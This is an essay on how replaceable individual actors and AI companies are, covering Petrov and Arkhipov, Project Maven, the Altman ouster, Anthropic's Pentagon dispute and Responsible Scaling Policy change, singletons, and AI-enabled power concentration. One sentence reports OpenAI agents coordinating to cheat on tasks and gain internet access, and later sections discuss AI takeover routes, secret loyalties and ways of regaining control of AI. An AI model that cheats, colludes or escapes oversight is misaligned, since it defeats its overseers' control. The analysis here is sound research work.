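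A list of shared discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out what only one person found and what nobody found. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, 26% of the apples have two or more hands on them, 37% have one and 37% have none. Someone who studied only the first group would think that every apple had a spare picker. But 58% of the apples that anyone touched had only one hand on them, and would have stayed on the tree without that person.

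Inventors gather around problems that look ready to be solved, so they duplicate each other's work more often than the blindfolded apple pickers in Price's orchard. Next year, someone may also make an invention that everyone missed this year. Still, examples such as aluminium can't establish that inventions in general are inevitable, because lists of inventions seldom include the ones people could have made but didn't, such as Aztec carts.

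### Two officers who said no

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov reported the warnings as a false alarm. He had no proof, but he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false warnings.

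Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have decided how to respond. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system. But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated.

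Another officer might have made the same judgement as Petrov, but Petrov doubted it because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to follow orders. If a different officer had a 50% chance of reporting an attack, and the leadership had a 10% chance of retaliating after such a report, replacing Petrov would have created a 5% chance of nuclear war. These figures are invented, but they show that Petrov's decision could have been extremely important even if his superiors would probably have noticed the mistake.

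Fewer people could have stepped in for Vasily Arkhipov. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges around the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had no contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and told the crew to ready the torpedo. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped to calm him down. Arkhipov could have been on any of the brigade's four submarines.

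The story depends heavily on Orlov's memory, and historians disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. He might have calmed down without Arkhipov, or someone else on board might have objected. But officials in Moscow could not have corrected a mistake, because they did not know what was happening.

People remember Petrov and Arkhipov because their decisions seem to have mattered so much. Nobody tells stories about the many officers whose decisions would have made no difference, so we can learn little from these two cases about how often one person is decisive. They do show that one person can be, even at a fairly modest rank.

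### Who is easy to replace

Four conditions seem to make an actor easier to replace: other people are free to take over, demand for what the actor does is strong, the actor has few personal powers, and there is time to adjust. This list is a hypothesis that further cases could overturn, because it comes from comparing a few very different groups after seeing the results. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence because fewer other things differ.

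The evidence about open entry comes mainly from science. After a star scientist died, outsiders moved into the subfield, but fewer did so where the star's collaborators controlled grants or journals. Nobody had banned outsiders while the star was alive, so a powerful person's reputation can discourage people from entering a field that is formally open.

Demand helps explain why cartels and inventions recover from the loss of individuals. Drug buyers do not care who runs the cartel, and manufacturers did not care whether Hall or Héroult made aluminium cheap. But demand attracts replacements only for the parts of the work that people want. Few people were asking for the particular ideas that newcomers brought to a dead scientist's subfield, and no customer was waiting for Gray's telephone.

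The contrast between autocrats and democratic leaders is the best evidence about personal powers. An autocrat with no legislature can choose policies alone, so a successor with other views can change a country's direction. A prime minister's powers belong mostly to the office, and parliament limits how any holder uses them. Cartel bosses complicate this pattern. Calderón and colleagues describe them as having almost absolute control over their lieutenants, yet the drug trade continued after their removal, with new routes and new managers. Their removal still changed a great deal for people living nearby.

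A replacement can only make a difference if there is time to act before the outcome is fixed. A scientific subfield had years to attract newcomers, and the cartel in Jalisco had months to settle on a new leader. Petrov's superiors would have had minutes to discover an error, and on B-59 only the people already on board could have stopped the captain. When time is that short, an organisation can depend on whoever is on duty, even if it has many other qualified people.

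## AI companies that refused work, pledged to pause or removed a leader

Companies can also leave a role, or try to, while others are ready to fill it. There are four well-documented cases in the AI industry, but they are weaker evidence than sudden deaths because none of the withdrawals was random. They are also not independent, since all four are American and involve a few companies that watch one another closely. The cases can show who stepped in, how quickly, and whether the replacement did the same thing on the same terms, but not how often a refusal matters, because they are famous cases, like those of Petrov and Arkhipov.

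### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and Google helped it analyse footage from surveillance drones. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. That June the company said it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

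Other companies soon took up the work, though accounts differ on which ones. Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) reported in March that Anduril, a defence start-up, had joined the project. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) named the data company Palantir in December, while Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* cites a report that Microsoft and Amazon took on the work. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that Palantir and Anduril "took over" from Google, because public records do not show what work Amazon and Microsoft continued to do. Still, the Pentagon had at least one new supplier within a year of Google's announcement.

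The project then grew far beyond drone footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts intelligence from many sources on one map, suggests which forces could strike a target, and lets the user order the strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Google's exit did not stop the project. It may have delayed it, but nobody can know how Maven would have developed if Google had stayed.

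Palantir would now be much harder to replace than Google was. Poulson reports that the Pentagon has certified Palantir as the only possible supplier of the Maven Smart System, partly because a competitor would need dozens or even hundreds of extra connections to data sources. A company may therefore have less effect by leaving a project in its second year than in its ninth.

The protest had a clearer effect on Google itself, which stayed wary of defence work for years. But in February 2025 the company removed the pledge on weapons from its public principles, and in 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that about 1,000 employees signed a letter against the deal, but management did not give way. Layoffs had weakened the staff's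 position, and a former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. The first protest's success may have prompted these closures and so made the second protest less likely to succeed.

### Five days without Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled the company, so the directors did not need the investors' consent. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

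The board immediately appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had resigned the day Altman was dismissed, and on 20 November Microsoft said it would hire both men to run a new AI team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who was one of the four directors behind the dismissal.

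Investors also pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so the staff had a financial reason to support him as well as loyalty. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside law firm concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

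Studies of leaders who died in office cannot cover a case like Altman's, in which the removed leader could negotiate his return. The directors had the legal power to replace Altman but could not make the staff and investors accept a successor. Microsoft's offer probably mattered so much because it let employees threaten to leave together, without each worrying about leaving alone.

Someone else might still have been able to run OpenAI, since neither successor had more than a few days to try. The research may not have depended on OpenAI either, because much of it would probably have continued at Microsoft if the staff had left. The board could more easily have changed who owned the research than stopped it.

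### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

By 2025 Maven had another supplier with reservations, Anthropic, whose AI model Claude powered the language features of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Its terms banned two uses: lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance.

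On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's leaders that the department "had many other vendors to choose from". He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use a law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat suggests Anthropic was harder to replace than Hegseth had said.

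Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's wording days earlier, although Nolan places xAI's deal after the break with Anthropic.

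The Pentagon signed a deal for a replacement for Claude within hours, but getting one working took longer. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, whereas Trump gave the military six months to phase it out. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, said he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily", because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. By April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Even after Google had signed, CSIS could not say which rival model, if any, would replace Claude in Maven.

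### Whether OpenAI kept the same two limits

Altman said OpenAI's agreement contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted. But OpenAI had also accepted use for "any lawful purpose", and Kahn noted that it was unclear how both could be true. OpenAI then published part of the contract, which allowed all lawful uses but cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

The difference matters wherever the law allows something that Anthropic's terms would have banned. For example, a government agency can legally buy Americans' phone location data from brokers, and an AI could combine those records to track millions of people. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the contract banned mass domestic surveillance. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that she also conceded OpenAI could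 not protect against an agency buying commercial data.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the published text seemed to hold the Pentagon to current interpretations of surveillance law. He saw less protection on weapons, because those limits came from the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change at any time.

OpenAI replied that contracts were only part of its protection. It said it would also run the models in the cloud, involve its own security-cleared staff, and use filters to refuse forbidden requests. It added a third limit, on "high-stakes automated decisions". Anthropic had no comparable way to enforce its terms, because it could not see how the military used Claude or block uses that broke them. OpenAI's arrangement could therefore be stronger in practice, if the filters work and the Pentagon does not interfere with them. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who works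 on AI safety, called the added limits "window dressing". Altman admitted that the deal was rushed, later called it "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the whole contract. The published part suggests OpenAI kept some of the limit on surveillance and less of the limit on weapons.

### What a refusal costs

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals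 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that "overly constrained AI models" would shut down during an operation. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic could not switch off or alter a model once the military had it. Both can be right, because a model's built-in restrictions could make it refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

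On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California and Washington rulings both stand.

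The outcome will affect how easily the Pentagon can replace the next company that refuses its demands. Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 1% of the $18 billion or more in revenue that it reportedly expected in 2026 alone. But Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions, and it argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If refusing one contract can endanger a company's other business, fewer companies will refuse, and the Pentagon will find replacements more easily.

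Refusing also brought Anthropic some customers. Critics of OpenAI's deal urged people to switch chatbots, and Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store.

### A promise to pause

On the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic also dropped a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

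Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. The new version turns some of the most demanding safeguards, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Instead of promising to pause, Anthropic now publishes a list of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. It kept its existing safeguards and said it would try to match a rival's better ones if the cost was similar. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

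The company's main reason was that if it stopped alone, others would continue, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This second argument is good, and it would have some force even if the company had no rivals.

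Critics object that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding. Its employees had told some of them that the policy would constrain the company, but a promise does little to constrain a company that can cancel it when it becomes expensive. They also argue that a pause might have been a credible warning that prompted governments to act. Defenders of the change answer that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and would help its competitors raise money.

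Williams and Freund first disliked the change but became more positive, mainly because they value the new reports and prefer honesty to a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely. Since October 2024, an escape clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They still think the company should do more to promote regulation if it believes the problem is that any developer would lose too much by stopping alone.

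Anthropic never paused under the old policy, so this case cannot show what a pause would have done. The effect on rivals of removing the promise to pause may take years to appear.

### Whether others would have continued anyway

A company's belief that others will continue if it stops can be true whatever the company does, or acting on the belief can help make it true. For Maven, the belief was mostly true whatever Google did. Anduril and Palantir wanted defence work, and nothing suggests they would have held back if Google had stayed out longer.

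In the Pentagon dispute, much of the evidence for the claim that there were "many other vendors" came from the companies' own choices. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits earlier that week, and many OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting them too. If OpenAI and Google had also refused, Hegseth would still have had xAI, but not "many other vendors", and he would have had more reason to compromise, especially with Claude so hard to remove from classified systems. Instead, each company that signed made the claim more accurate by the time the next one decided. By May, as Nolan points out, Google could defend its deal by saying that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

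Anthropic's change of policy shows how a company's starting point can affect whether strong safeguards last. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If two equally advanced companies both followed the old rule, each would see the other's strong safeguards and keep its own. If both followed the new rule, each would wait for the other, and neither would strengthen its commitments. The companies are equally willing to cooperate in both cases, but only the old rule lets them do so without an agreement.

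A third company that ignores safeguards would undo this result, because the first two could then fall back to weaker safeguards even under the old rule. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on whether at least one serious rival would continue whatever Anthropic did. That seems likely, given how many companies and countries are developing AI, but Anthropic's decision could still affect how likely it is. Suppose that rivals have a 95% chance of continuing if Anthropic continues, and an 80% chance if it stops and explains why. With these invented figures, Anthropic would be right to expect rivals to continue in either case, but stopping would still lower the chance by 15 percentage points.

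Anthropic could publicly offer to pause if named rivals did the same. The offer would test the belief that they would continue anyway, and it would disrupt Anthropic's work less than a pause, because Anthropic would have to stop only if they accepted. A refusal would be some evidence for the belief, although rivals might also refuse because they doubted the offer.

### Changing the terms of the job

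A company that others could replace may still influence how its replacements behave. The best evidence is Anthropic's safety framework, which the company has now weakened. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund say that many of these companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that such frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

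Anthropic deserves only part of the credit for other companies' safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, so some would probably have written one without Anthropic's example. But Anthropic probably influenced what the frameworks contained, because rivals and officials had its finished document to work from. It had this influence as a leading developer, which gives some support to its argument for staying in the race. That influence could now lower standards, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the new version of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

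The effect of Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 is harder to judge. It had made the two limits a public issue before OpenAI signed, and OpenAI then had to explain to its employees and customers how it had kept them. Without that scrutiny, OpenAI would probably have put less about surveillance and weapons in its contract. The pressure seems to have faded by the time Google signed. Under its agreement, the military "should not" use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock added that Google must remove safeguards that interfere with lawful uses. One Google researcher said that some colleagues did not know about the letter opposing the deal.

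A company's influence lasts longer once it becomes law, because the company can no longer undo it by changing its own policy, which it can do in a day. Even as Anthropic loosened its voluntary commitments, it had to publish a separate framework to comply with laws that grew out of policies like its own.

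## Whether a world authority or a superintelligence could do it

The AI companies in the Pentagon dispute had rivals, a government above them and employees who could object. Most actors that have tried to steer a large system have faced similar constraints, and have relied on people, who can read and remember only a limited amount. Some of the limits on steering may therefore apply only to actors like these. A world authority would have no rivals. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best people at almost every mental task, would not have human limits on reading and memory.

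### An actor without rivals

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. It need not run everything, and a machine might only keep the peace and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

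The main attraction of a singleton is that it would have no competitors. It could slow the race to automate in Critch's production web, for example, with limits that no company could escape by moving abroad. It could also end an arms race in which each side would rather stop but fears that the other won't.

But a ruler with no rivals may still not know what a policy will do. Dörner's players had dictatorial powers over Tanaland and still caused a famine. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes effective control, so a world government that couldn't collect its taxes wouldn't count as one. The definition therefore can't show that a singleton is possible.

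Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because people have organised on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. This is weak evidence, since some of the largest organisations, such as the British Empire, broke up. Better surveillance technology would make a singleton easier to establish, but cryptography could make it harder.

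### What a superintelligence could know

Wolpert's theorems allow one forecaster to infer all the others, so they do not rule out a superintelligence that predicts everyone else. It could also avoid many of the failures in the prediction contests, because some of them came from missing information. The Dutch registers did not record who wanted a child, but an AI that talked with people every day would often have that information.

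A superintelligence could also forecast and test the effects of far more policies. Alexander notes that a first-rate forecast used to require hiring a team of experts, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks. A superintelligence could forecast the effect of every proposed change to every bus timetable, then check its forecasts against the results. It could also run experiments. Stockholm learned a lot from switching a single congestion charge on and off. A superintelligence that set fares in thousands of towns could vary them at random and learn what each change caused.

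Some outcomes would still depend on chance. Even if a superintelligence knew everything about the couples trying for a baby in the earlier example, it might be wrong about a quarter of them. But an actor can sometimes influence what it cannot predict. Nobody could have predicted which songs would become hits in Music Lab, yet whoever ran the website could have favoured a song by changing what visitors saw.

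### Making the system easier to steer

An actor can also simplify a system instead of understanding it better. The sluice keeper in the earlier example had too few responses for a river with eight possible heights. Suppose an upstream dam limited the river to two of those heights, 11 and 15 decimetres. The keeper could then hold the river at exactly 11 by opening the sluice whenever the water arrived at 15, without learning anything new about rivers. Similarly, a government that made every car take its route from a central computer would not need to predict how drivers choose routes.

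Dictators have a similar problem with their own officials. They need generals, police and censors, but capable subordinates are dangerous to them, so they often appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument, made with the security expert Bruce Schneier, that AI offers dictators two solutions. They can use it to monitor officials more closely, for example by flagging changes in someone's spending or meetings, or to replace them.

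Obedience helps a ruler achieve some goals more than others. It may keep the streets quiet, but developing new medicines requires people who try things the ruler has not thought of. Simplifying a system can also damage it, as German foresters found when their tidy rows of trees exhausted the soil. A superintelligence might detect such damage much sooner, but only if it was measuring soil quality.

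### More AI means more to predict

AI that helps an actor model the world also adds to what the actor has to model. The best chess program can beat any person, but it can't count on beating a copy of itself. Similarly, a superintelligence that predicted people very well might have to predict an economy where equally capable AI systems made many of the decisions. Those systems would amount to one actor with it if they shared its goals and cooperated, but no one knows how to guarantee that they would.

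Even the companies that build AI systems cannot reliably predict them. According to Huxiu's *AI发展警告* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI is grown more than designed, and that the results of large-scale training surprise its creators. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet.

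A singleton could ban other advanced AI systems, but it would then have to do their work itself, perhaps by running many copies of itself that might come to disagree. Gunitsky retells a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about a paranoid king who kills his ministers and family, then has engineers extend his body into every corner of the capital so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him.

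A human world authority would have more familiar factions. Like Britain's National Coal Board, it would look like a single actor from outside while its departments pursued different aims. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI makes a state more capable but leaves its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. Rulers have traditionally guarded against coups by dividing their soldiers among rival forces. Dividing control of computers gives similar protection only if no coalition can block every way of regaining control.

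For example, suppose a president can regain control of the government's AI by cutting its power, switching to a backup or revoking its passwords. If one cloud company runs both the backup and the password system, it and the electricity supplier can together block all three routes. Mathematicians call such a group a hitting set because every route depends on at least one of its members. A fourth route would help only if it depended on neither company.

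### Errors with no outside check

Bostrom's main worry is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake it, its people can leave, and foreign inventions and examples can reach those who stay. No outside society could correct a singleton in these ways, and good enough surveillance could prevent challenges from within forever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies to reduce this danger.

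Whether one authority is safer than many depends on how far its mistakes spread. Suppose the world has ten countries with equal populations, and any government has a 10% chance of adopting a ruinous policy. On average, a tenth of humanity suffers at first, whether the ten governments choose separately or one chooses for everybody. But if the ten choose independently, the chance that all of them adopt a ruinous policy is one in ten billion, so at least one country will almost always have a better policy for the others to copy.

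Now suppose that each government has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills everyone on Earth. With ten governments, the chance of at least one such accident is 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single, equally careful government. Supporters of a singleton tend to have this kind of mistake in mind, while opponents tend to think of the first kind.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, and that anyone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. The lack of outside societies is only part of an explanation, because voters and courts could still correct a democratic world republic from within, as long as it continued to obey them.

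### One Western AI project

The same trade-off arises in proposals to merge the West's most advanced AI work into one project. The goal of that work is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines three effects of a merger.

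Companies that race one another may neglect safety, and a single project would have no Western competitors. But teams inside it could still race, and governments could regulate several companies instead of creating a single project. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

The effect on a race with China is less clear. Combining Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at a dangerous moment. But suppose the lead is twelve months and a merger adds six. If China responds by merging its own projects and also gains six months, the lead is still twelve months, and both countries reach the dangerous moment sooner.

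A merger would also concentrate power. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose misconduct. Competing companies have to sell good products to survive, but a single project would sell its best systems to everyone else only as a matter of policy, which its leaders could reverse. The project would probably also work more closely with the American government, making each less independent of the other. Rules could limit the project, but Forethought doubts that they would hold once it became very powerful.

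A single merged project might protect its models from theft better, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought concludes that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear, but guesses that it would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power.

That guess depends partly on the chance that AI escapes human control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a resulting catastrophe below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce it even slightly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports both sides. Because there were several companies, Anthropic could refuse publicly, but the government was also able to sign with another company within hours.

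Forethought disputes the view, held by some people, that AI projects will inevitably merge because training will become too expensive for more than one. It argues that a second project can be profitable whenever total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. If AGI costs $40 billion to train and brings in $100 billion, two projects that split the revenue evenly would each make $10 billion in profit. Forethought also suggests ways to stop a leading company from pulling too far ahead, such as making it sell rivals access to models almost as good as its best.

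A single company can also hope to get far enough ahead to make AI safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticises a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under it, the more responsible companies would build powerful AI as fast as they could, then use their lead to make it safer before releasing it. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans for dominance, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". The plan could also fail if two companies each think they are the responsible one, since both will speed up and neither may gain the lead it requires.

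### Small groups that use AI to seize power

One actor could also gain control without anyone agreeing to a merger. Coup leaders need soldiers and officials to obey them, and soldiers and officials often decide based on who seems to be winning and whom others will support. AI could reduce this dependence by doing the work of people who might refuse. Forethought also warns of secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI to serve them while it appears to serve its official owner. A single project could hide these loyalties more easily because fewer independent experts could find them.

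*Paths to extreme power concentration* (by the pseudonymous nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. If there were a 50% chance of both conditions being met, this scenario would contribute about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk. The estimate combines gut feeling with a simple model that is also based on gut feelings, so the ranking of the routes to such control is more useful than the number.

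Most of the risk in this estimate involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see the danger and has the means to stop it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* similarly treats a gradual consolidation of power as more plausible than a coup.

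Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. Steckler mainly discusses AI systems that act on their own, so the objection applies less to a president who already commands an army.

Seizing power is also easier than using it well. A small group might control every ministry and still be unable to raise farm output or predict a recession, as many dictators have been. AI would help such a group govern, but the group would have to trust its AI a great deal, because it would have removed many of the people who could have checked the AI.

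### Whether anyone should hand over decisions

People in the AI industry also disagree about whether an AI should run the world even if it could. Critics call the view that it should "handoverism". *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) cites an essay in which Alexander prefers to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, provided people have first satisfied themselves that its values are right. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, and how the rest of humanity would get to consent.

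In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, also without naming Anthropic, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

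Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and compared letting AI govern to accepting an autocracy because it makes decisions faster. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

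Observers disagree about how far to believe Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that other Anthropic leaders have supported a handover much more explicitly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. Amodei, Altman and Wang seem to agree on the main point, since Altman has also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

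Amodei's distinction is useful because the evidence for the two cases is so different. A regulator can compare AI drivers with human ones over millions of journeys and take the AI off the road if it does worse. But nobody can compare a world governed by an AI with the same world governed by people, and people might be unable to reverse the decision to let an AI govern. A good safety record at driving is therefore weak evidence that an AI could govern well.

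Proving that an AI could steer the world would not settle whether it should. Amodei's comparison with autocracy would still apply even if the AI made better decisions than any parliament. Someone might also favour handing control to an AI without believing that it could steer the world precisely, if they thought people would do worse.

The distinction may be hard to maintain in practice. If AI systems draft the laws, manage the banks and run the laboratories, each may only be completing a task, yet people could lose control of the whole without deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard that many in the industry expect AI to take over because they think it is inevitable, not good, and he urged the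 audience to reject that view (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

Mowshowitz thinks the companies that reject a handover have no workable alternative, and that the only better plan is not to build superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI and keeping trustworthy systems more capable than untrustworthy ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require limiting how fast AI improves, and that Barak does not know a good way to do that.

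## Ways to govern a system that no one fully understands

People who want humans to stay in charge of AI still have to explain how to govern a system that no one fully understands. Governments have managed similar problems with methods that require less knowledge than a complete plan would. For example, a treaty can bind companies that would otherwise take one another's place, without anyone having to predict what each company will do.

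### Rules that bind everyone

If customers would just switch to a rival when one company stops selling a product, a useful rule has to cover the rival too. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an example. It limits the gases that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A company that stopped making CFCs on its own would have lost sales while its rivals supplied the same gas.

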